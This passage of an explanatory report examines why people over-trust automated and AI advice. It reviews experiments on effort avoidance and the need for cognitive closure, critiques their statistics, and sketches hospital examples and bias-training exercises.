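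Saving effort this way is reasonable until the clerk misjudges the chance of an error or the size of the loss. A clean record can easily mislead her about the chance. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple way to estimate risk from experience, puts the chance of an error at 1 / (n + 2) after n correct answers in a row. After eleven correct amounts, the estimate is 1/13, or 7.7%, and by the cost-benefit rule she should stop checking.

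But software that is wrong 10% of the time has a 31% chance (0.9¹¹) of getting eleven amounts in a row right. Because the clerk catches only 60% of errors, she finds one in just 6% of her checks, so the chance that she finds none in eleven checks is 51% (0.94¹¹). About half of the clerks who reasoned this way would stop checking software they should keep checking. They would then find no more errors and have no reason to start again.

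An average error rate can also hide the cases that need a check. Suppose the software misreads 32% of handwritten invoices and 2% of printed ones, and one invoice in ten is handwritten. Checking a handwritten invoice saves 0.32 × 0.6 × 100 ≈ 19 minutes, and checking a printed one saves about 1, so the clerk should check every handwritten invoice and skip the printed ones. A clerk who knew only the overall error rate of 5% might check none.

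The clerk may misjudge the loss because it falls on somebody else. If another department spends the 100 minutes correcting a wrong payment, she saves 5 minutes by skipping the check and never sees the time lost. Skipping it makes sense for her but is bad for the company.

The rule ignores the fact that people sometimes "correct" advice that was right. If the clerk wrongly changes 2% of the correct amounts, and each mistake also takes 100 minutes to put right, then at a 10% error rate she loses on average 0.90 × 0.02 × 100 = 1.8 minutes per check. The gain falls from 6 minutes to 4.2, so checking is no longer worthwhile.

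### Experiments that changed the cost of checking

If people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits in roughly this way, they should follow more wrong advice when checking takes more effort and less when a right answer is worth more to them. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) tested this in five experiments with 731 people. Participants had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. In pilot studies, people working alone were right 83.5% of the time, so participants had little accuracy to gain by copying the AI.

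The mazes were small (10 by 10 squares), medium (25 by 25) or large (50 by 50). Some participants saw only the suggested exit, while others also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, this path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the mistake.

People who saw only the suggestion followed wrong advice more often in medium mazes than in small ones. The highlighted path made no clear difference in small or medium mazes, but it reduced over-reliance in large ones, where it saved the most work. Vasconcelos and colleagues then gave another group the path as written directions ("left, up, right"), which take longer to follow. In medium and large mazes, this group followed more wrong advice than people with the highlighted path, and did no better than people who saw only the suggestion. In a small exploratory test, 15 people saw a path that turned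 blue after it crossed a wall, and none of them followed any wrong advice.

Maze size alone is weak evidence about effort, because people may try hard on a large maze and still fail. The researchers also chose small mazes that all six of their testers solved, and larger ones that at least one tester did not solve. The experiment with pay gives better evidence. In it, 114 people each solved large mazes for 1 cent per correct answer in one half of the session and for 50 cents in the other. They followed wrong advice less often when they could earn 50 cents, although the mazes were no easier in that half. At least some of the over-reliance at 1 cent therefore came from not trying.

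In the last experiment, Vasconcelos and colleagues measured how much pay people would give up to avoid effort. They offered 76 people a choice between a maze with only a suggestion for 100 credits and a maze with an explanation for fewer credits, and adjusted the lower offer after each choice. Participants gave up about 19 more credits for an explanation that highlighted the path than for one that gave written directions. The difference was worth just under 2 cents, but the amount of work it saved was also small.

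The stakes in these mazes were low, and a careful person could always prove a wrong suggestion wrong by finding a wall in the way. A radiologist who doubts an AI's reading of a scan has no such conclusive check, so making checking easier may help her less.

### When correcting an error takes extra work

Effort can also matter after a person has noticed an error. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to review greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. For each of ten tables, participants marked the AI's figure as correct or incorrect. Half also had to type the right figure whenever they marked one as incorrect, so accepting a figure was less work for them than rejecting it.

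The people who had to type in a replacement rejected fewer figures and missed more errors. This fits the effort account, but Beck and colleagues describe the tendency as weak. The requirement also did not make people less accurate overall. They handled 68% of the figures correctly, against 66% for people who only had to mark them, because they also rejected fewer correct figures. Perhaps finding a replacement sometimes showed them that the original was right.

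The size of that benefit can be estimated from the last seven tables, which the researchers scored. In these, four figures were wrong and three were right. Accuracy rose by two percentage points even though people missed more of the four errors, so the share of correct figures they rejected must have fallen by roughly five points or more. That fall would matter more in a workplace where most of the advice is right, and the same requirement might improve accuracy further there while still letting more errors through.

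Beck and colleagues also offered half of the participants a £0.75 bonus if they were among the most accurate 10%, but this had no meaningful effect. The maze experiment may have had a different result because it paid for every right answer, which is a stronger reason to check than a small prize that nine people in ten will not win. The task may also have been too hard for extra effort to help, since people who don't know a reporting rule won't find a breach of it by looking harder. Participants caught 82% of errors that resembled typing mistakes and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules.

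The experiment also tested whether early experience with the AI changes how people treat its later advice. The first three figures were all correct for some participants and all wrong for others. This made no clear difference to how they handled the other seven. The result is only weak evidence against the idea that a run of correct advice makes people check less, because the run was just three figures long. Also, nobody told the participants which figures were wrong, so those who had not checked had learned nothing about the AI.

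### People who leave decisions to others

Some people may be more inclined than others to let a machine decide. Mei, Pang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Passing the Buck to AI* with 810 volunteers from 69 countries. They preregistered the study, putting their hypotheses on record in advance. Participants filled in a questionnaire about how they make decisions, including how much they tend towards "buck-passing", or leaving decisions to someone else. They then judged whether ten statements about food were facts or myths. For each statement, they could choose to see ChatGPT's answer and then its explanation. ChatGPT's answer was wrong for four of the ten statements.

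People with high buck-passing scores looked at ChatGPT's answer for 33% of the statements, and people with low scores for 25%. High scorers also spent less time on the explanations they opened. Time fell by 0.4 seconds for each point on a 12-point scale, so a person at the top would spend about five seconds less than one at the bottom, compared with an average of 14 seconds. The link between buck-passing and looking at the answer became weaker once Mei and colleagues took age, education, knowledge of nutrition and opinions of AI into account (p = 0.06).

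When ChatGPT was wrong, participants correctly judged 23% of the statements for which they had looked at its answer and 57% of those for which they had not. When it was right, the figures were 90% and 84%. Some of the gap when ChatGPT was wrong probably arose because people looked when they were unsure, and would have made more mistakes on those statements anyway. Buck-passers did somewhat worse than others after seeing wrong answers, but the difference was not significant. The study shows that they consult ChatGPT more often and read its reasons more quickly, but not that they over-rely on it more.

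Mei and colleagues suggest that buck-passers turn to the AI because making decisions stresses them and they have little confidence in their own choices, so buck-passing may not be about avoiding effort. Making the AI's advice easier to check might not help someone whose difficulty is having to decide.

### Does need for cognition predict over-reliance?

Need for cognition is a more direct measure of a person's attitude to mental effort. Researchers usually assess it with a short questionnaire. One item, used in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), reads "Learning new ways to think doesn't excite me very much". People who agree with it get a lower score. If over-reliance comes from avoiding effort, people with low scores should follow wrong advice more often.

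The evidence that over-trust comes from avoiding mental effort is mixed. In *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) asked 288 people to accept or reject eight loan applications, most of them with help from an AI that was right about five of the eight. When participants had explanations of the AI's advice, high and low scorers on need for cognition did not differ significantly in accuracy (p = 0.78) or in how difficult they found the decisions (p = 0.47).

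The trait may still make a difference. The reported estimate and its standard error are compatible with high scorers having anywhere from about 15% lower to 25% higher odds of a correct decision. Over-reliance and under-reliance also both reduce accuracy, so a difference in one could cancel out a difference in the other.

Pitts, Rani and colleagues (2025), in *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education*, measured how often students followed bad advice separately from how often they rejected good advice. Fifty students solved 14 programming problems with a chatbot that gave misleading advice on six of them. Students with a higher need for cognition, meaning they enjoyed thinking more, showed more appropriate reliance (a correlation of 0.37) and rejected good advice less often (−0.31). But the trait had no significant link with following bad advice.

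The sample of 50 people was too small to be conclusive, since a correlation weaker than about 0.28 would not reach significance. The questionnaire also covered thinking about programming, such as wanting to understand how code works, so the scores may partly reflect skill. Students' programming knowledge had almost exactly the same correlation with appropriate reliance as their need for cognition did.

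Other researchers have found a difference. Cau and Spano describe a nutrition experiment by Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in which people with a high need for cognition generally performed better, and one by Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in which they learned more from explanations that came without a recommendation. Cau and Spano suggest that the trait shows up mainly when people have to ask for an explanation or give their own answer first, because an interested person then has a chance to do more. This is plausible, but Gajos and Mamykina's experiment is an exception, and so is an earlier experiment of Cau and Spano's own, in which people could call up explanations of an AI's advice on job applications and the trait made no difference.

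Task difficulty may also matter. Vasconcelos and colleagues expected the highlighted path's benefit in large mazes to depend on people's need for cognition, but found no such effect. They suggest that the large mazes were so laborious that even people who like thinking gave up. In an exploratory analysis of the medium mazes, the path did make less difference to people with a higher need for cognition.

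Willingness to think does not guarantee better checking. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), people looked for errors in AI-written plans and drafts. Those who scored higher on a related trait, actively open-minded thinking (the willingness to consider evidence against one's own views), were less accurate (odds ratio 0.72).

Given these results, a trainer should not use need for cognition to decide who needs training. Attitudes to AI were a better guide in the emissions experiment. Beck and colleagues had asked 1,230 of the participants about their attitudes a week before the experiment, and those with more negative views missed fewer errors and were more accurate overall, though they also rejected more correct figures. More than half of the scored figures were wrong, which favoured sceptics. They might lose their advantage with a tool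 that is nearly always right.

### Effort or attention

Over-reliance may instead come from the way people divide their attention. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, proposes this explanation for both complacency and automation bias. They conclude that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. The students in Skitka's flight experiment were in this position because they had to steer while they watched the gauges.

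The maze experiments are harder to explain by people having too much to watch. Participants had only one task and still followed wrong advice, so over-reliance does not require a competing task. They also followed wrong advice less often when they were paid more. Extra pay gives people a reason to make an effort, but it should help less when someone is already trying hard and has too much to watch.

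The two accounts overlap because checking a gauge takes a pilot's attention away from flying, which is one of the drawbacks of checking. To separate them, an experimenter could vary the length of a check and the number of other tasks independently. If people with nothing else to do follow more wrong advice when the check takes longer, effort is the better explanation. Attention is the better explanation if removing the other task eliminates most of the errors, even though the check takes just as long.

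Eye-tracking recordings can sometimes help, because a pilot who looks straight at a gauge reading in the red and does not react was not avoiding the effort of looking.

### Signs of effort avoidance in a workplace

When people over-trust automated advice to avoid effort, they make more errors as checking gets harder, and they skip checks instead of doing them badly. An employer can look for both signs in its own records. Suppose a hospital finds 100 cases in which its software suggested a wrong dose. It could compare the 50 in which the pharmacist could open the patient's kidney results with one click with the 50 in which the results were in a separate system with its own login.

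| | Results one click away | Results in a separate system |
|---|---|---|
| Opened the results and caught the error | 40 | 18 |
| Opened the results but accepted the dose | 5 | 2 |
| Accepted the dose without opening the results | 5 | 30 |
| Total wrong doses accepted | 10 of 50 (20%) | 32 of 50 (64%) |

The pharmacists accepted three times as many wrong doses when the results were harder to reach. When they opened the results, they missed about one error in ten in both systems (5 of 45 and 2 of 20). They accepted the extra wrong doses without opening the results, which suggests that the effort of reaching them was the cause. If the pharmacists had opened the results in nearly every case and still accepted 32 wrong doses, the hospital would have to look for another cause, such as a lack of skill or lapses of attention.

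The comparison is only fair if the two sets of cases are alike. Patients with results in a separate system might also be more seriously ill, with doses that are harder to judge. The hospital could avoid this problem by giving one-click access to a randomly chosen half of its pharmacists for a month. Deadlines can also make people skip checks, so the hospital should compare busy and quiet shifts.

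Records of clicks are more useful here than records of time. Beck and colleagues found that people spent an average of 55 seconds on the figures they judged correctly and the same on those they got wrong. But a click shows only that a pharmacist opened the results, and if staff know that the hospital counts clicks, some may open the results without reading them.

To find out whether the pharmacists had good reason to skip the checks, the hospital should then ask them how often they think the software is wrong and compare their answers with its real error rate. If they say 1% and the real rate is 10%, they are skipping checks they might think worthwhile if they knew the true figure. If their estimate is about right, they may be underestimating the harm a wrong dose does, or the login may take more time than the check is worth. Believing that the software is never wrong would not explain the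 pattern in the table, because pharmacists who believed that would have had no reason to open the results even when they were one click away.

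## Recognising over-trust that comes from wanting a quick answer

A doctor might read all of a patient's notes and test results, remain unsure, and then accept the software's diagnosis as soon as it appears because doing so ends her uncertainty. Putting the results one click away would not help her, since she has already read them.

The motive for this kind of over-trust is the need for closure. The social psychologists Arie Kruglanski and Donna Webster set out a theory of it in *Motivated closing of the mind* (1996), which treats it as both a trait and a temporary state.

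### Seizing and freezing

In this theory, need for closure inclines people to reach an answer as soon as possible (urgency) and to keep it for as long as possible (permanence). Psychologists call the resulting behaviour "seizing" and "freezing". A person seizes on the first usable answer, even if the evidence for it is thin, and then freezes on it, so later evidence has less effect than it should.

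*Trusting others* (Acar-Burkay, Fennis and Warlop, 2014) cites earlier experiments that support both parts of the theory. People with a high need for closure give more weight to the first things they learn about someone and rely more on stereotypes, which fits seizing. They are also harder to persuade and less sensitive to alternative explanations, which fits freezing.

*The Psychology of Closed Mindedness* (Kruglanski, 2004) distinguishes wanting any definite answer from wanting a particular one. A traveller looking up her departure gate wants to know the number but doesn't care what it is, whereas a patient waiting for a biopsy result usually cares very much what it says. If a doctor just wants a definite answer, we would expect her to accept a worrying diagnosis from the software as readily as a reassuring one, provided it is definite. If she accepts only the reassuring ones, wishful thinking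 is a better explanation.

Kruglanski also argues that people could not function without closing their minds at some point. There is always more information to collect, and an emergency doctor who never settled on a diagnosis would treat nobody. Settling is a mistake when she does it before considering available evidence that could change her decision. He adds that people can often reopen a question once they notice the harm a wrong answer could do.

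### Measuring the need and what raises it

*Individual differences in need for cognitive closure* (Webster and Kruglanski, 1994) introduced a questionnaire for the trait. It covers five aspects: desire for predictability, preference for order and structure, discomfort with ambiguity, decisiveness, and closed-mindedness. The revised version has 41 statements, such as "I would rather make a decision quickly than sleep over it," which people rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree).

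Forty-one statements take a long time to answer on a busy ward. Roets and Van Hiel (2011), in *Item selection and validation of a brief, 15-item version*, used data from 1,584 people to choose three statements for each aspect, and found that the short version performed much like the full one. A single total can still hide differences that matter to a trainer. Two people may have the same total even though one decides quickly but changes her mind easily, while the other decides slowly and then won't reconsider. Critics of the original questionnaire also found that its statements did not all measure the same thing.

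Situations raise the need for closure by making it harder to leave a question open or more attractive to settle it. Kruglanski's research page, *The Need for Closure*, lists time pressure, fatigue, background noise and alcohol among the conditions that can do this, because they make information harder to process. A deadline also penalises having no answer. Time pressure, fatigue and background noise are common on a hospital night shift, so a doctor with a low score on the questionnaire may still be in a hurry to settle on an answer at five in the morning.

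Need for closure overlaps with the preference for mental ease, because settling early also saves work. Kruglanski and Webster write that seizing and freezing imply less processing of information. But the two motives can lead to opposite behaviour when no answer is available. A person avoiding effort will leave a hard question for somebody else, whereas a person who can't bear an open question may work late to settle it. Need for closure is therefore not simply the reverse of need for cognition, since someone can enjoy difficult problems and still hate leaving one unsolved.

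### One patient, two possible mistakes

A doctor near the end of a night shift has a patient with a slight fever, shortness of breath and chest pain that gets worse when he breathes in. An X-ray shows a faint shadow on one lung. This could be pneumonia or a blood clot in the lung, which need different treatments. The doctor is tired, the ward is noisy and four more patients are waiting, all of which raise her need for closure.

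The software gives the doctor a diagnosis of pneumonia with 92% confidence. It is the first definite answer she has had, and she seizes on it. She stops listing other illnesses that could explain the symptoms and orders antibiotics. Twenty minutes later, a nurse mentions that the patient's left calf is swollen, which can be a sign of a clot. If the doctor had known this earlier, she might have ordered a scan. But she has frozen on the software's diagnosis and wants to keep it, so she puts the swelling down to an old football injury.

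Suppose instead that the doctor examines the patient before opening the software, decides that he has pneumonia and tells his family. The software then suggests a clot. If she freezes on her own diagnosis, she will reject good advice, perhaps by blaming the suggestion on a poor X-ray. The same need for closure can therefore make her rely on the software too much or too little, depending on whether she sees its suggestion before or after making her own diagnosis.

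Need for closure does not predict over-reliance unless we know whether the person reached their own answer before seeing the software's. Even if they did, their answer may not satisfy the need if it was only a guess. A trainee who writes "pneumonia?" with no confidence still has an open question, and the software's answer may be the first to settle it.

The pathology experiment by Rosbach and colleagues contains a hint of both patterns. Experts who were more confident in their unaided estimates relied slightly less on the AI. Their reliance, measured from 0 to 1, was 0.03 lower for each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale, a borderline significant result. Experts who were more confident in their AI-aided estimates relied on the AI more, by 0.08 per point. But confidence is not the same as need for closure, since an expert may be confident because she is good at the task or because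 the AI's prediction was close to what she already thought.

### How anchoring and premature closure differ from it

Anchoring shifts a person's judgement, and it can do so while they still consider the question open. The doctor might put the chance of a clot at 10%, see the software's estimate of 40%, and move to 25%. She is still uncertain, so she orders a scan. If she were acting from a need for closure, she would want to stop at whichever diagnosis looked most likely and skip the scan.

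Premature closure is a diagnostic error in which a doctor stops considering reasonable alternatives before she has verified the diagnosis she has in mind. The term doesn't specify why she stopped. A doctor who is in no hurry may still stop too early because she never learned that a clot can look like pneumonia. Teaching her about clots would help her, but it would do little for a colleague who already knows about them and wants the matter settled.

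Need for closure doesn't always lead to error. If a scan can settle the question in ten minutes, the doctor who most dislikes uncertainty may be the first to order one. The need becomes dangerous when a definite answer is available before a reliable one, as when software gives a definite diagnosis before the blood test results are back.

Anchoring, the wish for a quick answer and premature closure can all occur in the same case. The software's figure of 92% may raise the doctor's estimate, her wish for an answer may lead her to stop considering other diagnoses, and a colleague reviewing the case would record premature closure. A reviewer who sees only the final diagnosis cannot tell how much each contributed.

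### Need for closure and trust in other people

In six studies, Acar-Burkay and colleagues found that people with a high need for closure trusted close friends more than strangers, while people with a low need did not distinguish between them in this way. In the first study, 38 graduate students filled in the need-for-closure questionnaire and played a hypothetical investment game with an anonymous partner. Students with a higher need for closure trusted the partner less, which suggests that the need does not increase trust in everyone.

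Acar-Burkay and colleagues argue that both high trust and low trust can satisfy the need for closure. People who trust someone completely don't have to think about what that person might do, and people who refuse to trust avoid the risk. Moderate trust means living with uncertainty. The researchers found the same pattern when they changed the situation to raise the need for closure, so personality differences are not the only explanation.

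The final study tested freezing. Participants received feedback about how trustworthy the other people had been. Those with a low need for closure adjusted their trust to fit the feedback, but those with a high need did not. If the same is true of trust in machines, some trainees could watch a program make mistakes and trust it just as much afterwards.

The study's finding may not apply to machines. Trusting a person means accepting that he might take advantage of you, and software has no such intentions. It is also unclear whether a diagnostic program is more like a friend or a stranger. The study suggests that a radiologist with a high need for closure might trust a program she has used for years and dismiss a new one in its first week, but it didn't test either possibility.

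### Need for closure and advice from experts

Yang and Li (2022), in *The Effects of Need for Cognitive Closure and Advice Quality*, measured how people used advice. They asked 145 university students with no experience of share trading to predict the prices of 30 Chinese shares. For each share, students studied a price chart, entered a prediction, saw an adviser's suggestion and entered a final prediction. They then learned the result, winning 10 points for a correct prediction and losing 10 for a wrong one. Yang and Li presented the adviser as a human expert. The adviser was right about 80% of the shares for some students and 60% for others.

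Yang and Li tried to raise students' need for closure with a countdown. Every student had 15 seconds to answer, and only half saw the countdown on the screen. This was a good way to separate the feeling of time pressure from an actual lack of time. But Yang and Li did not check with a questionnaire that the countdown raised need for closure. They inferred that it had from its effect on how students used the advice, which is the effect they had set out to explain.

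Students who saw the countdown gave the 60%-accurate adviser's advice more weight than students who did not, but the countdown made no difference with the 80%-accurate adviser. Students without a countdown used the better adviser more, while students with one used both about equally. If this is right, wanting a quick answer makes people less selective about advice.

Students rated the more accurate adviser higher (6.6 against 5.7), and the countdown had no significant effect on these ratings. Students with the countdown may therefore have known which advice deserved more weight but failed to use that knowledge. If so, teaching people a program's error rate would not be enough when they have to decide under time pressure.

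The result is fragile, however. When Yang and Li used the ordinary weight of advice, which ignored the direction of the change in their version, they found no significant effects at all (p = 0.58 for the combination of countdown and adviser). The effect appeared only when they added 1 to each weight and took the logarithm:

log weight = log₁₀(1 + |final prediction − first prediction| / |advice − first prediction|)

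The logarithmic scale is useful because a few extreme answers can dominate an average of the ordinary weights. If a student first predicts a price of 5.00, sees a suggestion of 5.10 and ends on 6.00, the ordinary weight is 10, while accepting the advice completely would give a weight of only 1. On the logarithmic scale, the two scores are much closer, at 1.04 and 0.30. But the researchers called the logarithmic measure "more sensitive" because it produced a significant result where the ordinary one did not, and a false positive would produce the same pattern.

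The analysis also treated the 4,350 predictions as if each came from a different person, when 145 people had made 30 each. If the correlation between one person's answers were only 0.05, the analysis would have to divide its test statistic by 1 + 29 × 0.05, or 2.45. The statistic would then fall from 9.4 to 3.8, just short of significance. The effect was small in any case, accounting for about 0.2% of the variation in how much advice people took.

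Students with the countdown also had slightly fewer points, but this adds little support. They were not significantly less accurate, and the analysis used each student's running total, so one early mistake counted again after every later share.

The theory of need for closure could also have explained the opposite result. Every student entered a prediction before seeing the advice, so those with a high need for closure might have stuck to their first answer. Yang and Li predicted that these students would take more advice instead. Perhaps beginners are too unsure of their first guess at a share price for it to satisfy that need, but to test this, a future experiment would have to measure how sure they are before showing them the advice.

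Both papers dealt with people, so we can only infer that need for closure affects reliance on machines. A direct test would randomly raise need for closure in some participants, check with a questionnaire that it had risen, and then give everyone automated advice that was sometimes wrong. It would also vary whether participants saw the advice before or after giving their own answer.

### Time pressure as indirect evidence

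Deadlines are a standard way to raise need for closure, and some studies have tested how time pressure affects people's use of automation. If the theory explains over-reliance, we might expect people in a hurry to rely more on automated advice, but the findings conflict. According to Rosbach and colleagues, Rice and colleagues (2008) found that people depended more on automation under time pressure, while Rieger and Manzey (2022) found that they relied on it less.

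Results on anchoring are also mixed. Rosbach and colleagues cite an experiment by Rastogi and colleagues (2022) in which people used an AI to predict students' performance. With less time, they were less able to move away from the AI's prediction. But in a study of how shoppers judge prices, Zong and Guo (2022) found that time pressure had no significant effect on anchoring.

The pathologists relied more on the AI when a countdown was running. This is consistent with seizing on an available answer, but they also had a good reason to give the AI's advice more weight, because their own judgement was less accurate under the countdown. Working alone, they were off by an average of 15.3 percentage points with the countdown, compared with 13.6 without it.

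Lack of time can also prevent a check that someone wanted to make. A person with ten seconds may accept a prediction because she has no time to count the cells, even if she would be content to leave the question open. Kossowska, Bukowski and Czarnek (2014) caution that time pressure may affect more than the motive to reach an answer. Any of these effects could raise reliance even if need for closure played no part.

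People under time pressure might rely less on advice because it takes time to read. Someone who forms an impression in two seconds may answer before taking in the machine's recommendation. Need for closure could explain that too, since she would be sticking with her own first impression. But a theory that can explain both more reliance and less gets little support from either result. Time-pressure experiments would be more informative if researchers controlled which answer people had first and predicted the direction of the effect in advance.

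Workplace deadlines may also work differently from a countdown. Rosbach and colleagues point out that pathologists usually feel pressed because they have many cases to get through. They can spend longer on a difficult case and make up the time on an easy one, which a ten-second limit doesn't allow.

### Signs of closure in a workplace

Someone who over-trusts advice because she wants an answer tends to stop looking once she has one, and to consider few alternatives. A hospital might see this in its records if doctors usually list three or four possible illnesses for an unclear case, but only one when the software's diagnosis is already on the screen. The shorter list is suggestive at best, because a doctor might also write one to save effort. The two motives are easier to tell apart when something about the work changes.

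| What changes | If the person wants closure | If the person is avoiding effort |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence against the advice appears without any work | She tends to ignore it or explain it away | She usually takes it into account |
| Checking becomes quicker | She makes about as many errors as before | She makes fewer errors |
| The software offers two equally likely answers | She keeps working until one is left | She picks one or leaves the question open |
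| She forms her own view before seeing the advice | She follows less wrong advice but rejects more right advice | She changes little, if she has done the same reading either way |

The doctor with the pneumonia patient shows the first of these signs. The nurse told her about the swollen calf, so she did not have to look for it, but she still explained it away. A pharmacist who accepts a wrong dose to avoid a slow login would probably act on the kidney results if a colleague read them out.

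The effect of forming a view first needs a careful test, because working out an answer takes effort. If doctors follow less wrong advice after recording a diagnosis, they may simply have read the notes more closely. A hospital could deal with this by having all its doctors read the same notes for the same length of time. Before seeing the software's answer, half would write down what they had found, and the other half would write down a diagnosis. Both groups would have done the reading, but only the second would have committed to an answer. The results might look like this if each group judged 200 cases and the software was right about 160 of them:

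| | Wrote down findings | Wrote down a diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice followed | 24 of 40 (60%) | 14 of 40 (35%) |
| Right advice rejected | 16 of 160 (10%) | 40 of 160 (25%) |

Doctors who had written down a diagnosis followed wrong advice less often, but they also rejected right advice more often. If they had become better at judging the advice, they should have made both errors less often. This suggests that they held on to their first answer. In this example, having doctors write down a diagnosis would also leave the hospital worse off, since it prevents 10 mistakes and causes 24.

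People can also hold on to a first answer for other reasons, such as wanting to look consistent or being confident in their own work. If need for closure is responsible, the difference between the two groups should be larger at the end of a long shift than at the beginning, and larger among doctors who score high on the 15-statement questionnaire. The hospital would have to keep those scores anonymous, because few doctors will tell an employer that they prefer to decide quickly.

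## Teaching people about the biases themselves

In a full lesson of bias training, trainees learn what the mental shortcut is and then do a task in which they are likely to rely on it. Afterwards they see their own mistakes and practise a way to avoid them, such as looking for evidence against the advice before accepting it.

Training needs to teach people how to counter a bias, because knowing about it doesn't tell them what to do differently. A radiologist who learns that the software's suggested category sways her might distrust every suggestion, including the correct ones. If she also learns to look for one feature of the image that the suggested category can't explain, she has a way to tell wrong suggestions from right ones.

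### An exercise for each shortcut

The two exercises described here are illustrations, and nobody has tested them in this form.

An exercise on people's tendency to avoid mental effort could give a trainee 40 invoice amounts read by software, four of them wrong. She can find each error by opening the original order in another window, but the trainer doesn't mention checking. Afterwards, the trainer shows her a record of what she did. She may have opened six of the orders and approved three of the wrong amounts without checking them. This is more persuasive than a lecture about cognitive misers because it shows her own behavior.

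Before starting the next batch, she decides which amounts she will check, such as those on every handwritten invoice and every payment above a certain sum. She then opens every one of those orders. Deciding in advance means she doesn't have to weigh the effort each time, when she is most tempted to skip the check. The trainer should also count how many correct amounts she changes.

An exercise on quick closure could reveal a medical case in stages. The trainee reads the symptoms, sees the software's diagnosis of pneumonia, and puts the chance of pneumonia at 80% and of a blood clot at 20%. Before reading further, she writes down a finding that would change her mind. She then reads that the patient's calf is swollen and that this is four times as common with a clot as with pneumonia. If those are the only two possibilities, the odds of pneumonia should fall from 4:1 to 1:1, which is a 50%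 chance. If her estimate drops only to 75%, the trainer can show her how much of the new evidence she discounted.

In most of the cases, the later findings should support the software's first diagnosis. Otherwise trainees would learn that the first diagnosis is usually wrong and apply that lesson on a ward where the software is usually right.

### A direct test with an unreliable aid

*Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, 2000) reports a test of whether teaching people about automation bias reduces their errors, and Skitka's report to NASA gives the details. Of the 144 students, 48 worked alone and 96 worked in pairs. They flew four simulated flights with the same joystick task, gauges and map as the earlier comparison of students with and without an aid. The aid again failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. In each pair, one student flew while the other helped watch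 the screen and worked through 75 multiplication problems.

As in the earlier experiment, all the students were told that only the aid could be wrong. One group was also told that they could check the aid's instructions, and a second group that they must. A third group was told that they must check, and also had a short lesson on automation bias. The lesson explained that people tend to over-rely on automated aids. It described omission and commission errors and how to avoid them, by checking every instruction and by watching the gauges and the map even when the aid announced nothing.

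| Instructions to students | Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| They could check the aid | 3.84 | 64% |
| They must check the aid | 3.31 | 55% |
| They must check the aid, plus the lesson on automation bias | 2.59 | 43% |

Students who had the lesson made about a third fewer commission errors than students given the usual instructions. This is a large effect for a few minutes of talk, though students who had the lesson still followed more than two in five of the aid's wrong instructions. Working in pairs did not help, and neither did the word "Verify", which the aid displayed with every instruction for half of the crews.

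It is less clear how much of the improvement came from learning about the bias. The group that had the lesson was also ordered to check, so the fair comparison is with the group that had only the order. The difference between them was 0.72 errors. Skitka reports this difference as significant, but the numbers in her report are inconsistent. If the 96 crews were split evenly between the groups, the averages and standard deviations give a test statistic (F) of about 3.8, not the 12.80 she reports. With the lower value, the group that had the lesson still did significantly better than the group given the usual instructions. But a difference between two groups would have to be about 1.1 errors to be significant, so the lesson may have added nothing to the order to check.

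The experiment also found no significant effect on omission errors. Students missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events, and about half of the crews missed at least one. Skitka concluded that the lesson reduced commission errors but not omission errors, and people usually quote this result.

The evidence for the second half of that conclusion is weak. If the lesson had cut omission errors by a third, as it did commission errors, they would have fallen by about 0.6 errors. With 32 crews in each group and scores as spread out as these were, the experiment had only about a 30% chance of detecting a drop of that size. The lesson may therefore have had a smaller effect on omission errors, or the same proportional effect that the experiment was too small to detect.

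An early summary of the research reports the opposite, that the training reduced omission errors among students. The averages in the full report and the abstract of the journal article both indicate that it reduced commission errors, so they are the better guide.

Skitka's report does not include how often the students rejected correct instructions, so we can't tell whether the lesson made them do so more often. Even a small rise could matter. The lesson reduced the share of wrong instructions that students followed by about 21 percentage points. If an aid is right 90% of the time, a rise of just over two percentage points in the share of correct instructions rejected would cancel that gain.

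### Why false instructions might be easier to catch

If the split is real, the most likely reason is that a wrong instruction reminds the trainee of the lesson. She sees the message and looks at the gauge before pressing the button. When the aid misses an event, she gets no such reminder, and to catch the event she has to keep scanning the gauges throughout a flight while steering with the joystick.

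The students in the lesson knew to keep watching even when the aid was silent, because the experimenters had told them to. But watching for missed events is harder than checking an instruction, which takes only a second or two. The watching takes effort for the whole flight and competes with the steering for attention, as the attention account of automation bias would predict.

Students may also find it harder to learn from omission errors. Someone who follows a false instruction may glance at the gauge a moment later and see that it was normal. But a gauge in the red zone returned to a safe value after ten seconds if nobody responded, so a student who missed it might never find out.

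To reduce omission errors, a lesson probably has to give trainees a cue to check the gauges that doesn't depend on the aid. For example, a pilot could scan them each time the aircraft passes a marked point on the map, whether or not the aid has announced anything. Skitka's lesson did not include this kind of practice. After the instructions and a demonstration, the students had one five-minute practice session before the flights began.

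The lesson also didn't explain why people over-rely on machines. It told students that the tendency exists and what to do about it, but didn't mention mental ease or the wish to settle a question. The study therefore tested teaching people about automation bias in general, not teaching them to recognise either shortcut.

### Professional crews

Students in a simulator have little at stake and no flying habits to fall back on. In a companion study published in 2001, Mosier and colleagues tested crews of professional pilots at NASA's Ames Research Center. The pilots still made both kinds of error, even with a second pilot in the cockpit, prompts on the display and explicit training to verify what the automation did. How well a crew did depended mostly on how important the event was and how well it had done on a comparison flight.

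Like pilots flying alone in earlier research, the crews also remembered signs of an engine fire that the simulator had never shown. A second pilot is a poor safeguard against such false memories if both pilots expect to have seen the same signs.

All of these pilots flew in pairs. Skitka notes that there was no comparison group of single pilots, which is why the student experiment tested people both alone and in pairs. The pilot study therefore shows that errors still occurred with a second pilot present, but not how much the second pilot helped. It is also weak evidence that bias training doesn't work on professionals. Experienced pilots have spent years with automation that was nearly always right, and a short briefing may do little to counter that experience.

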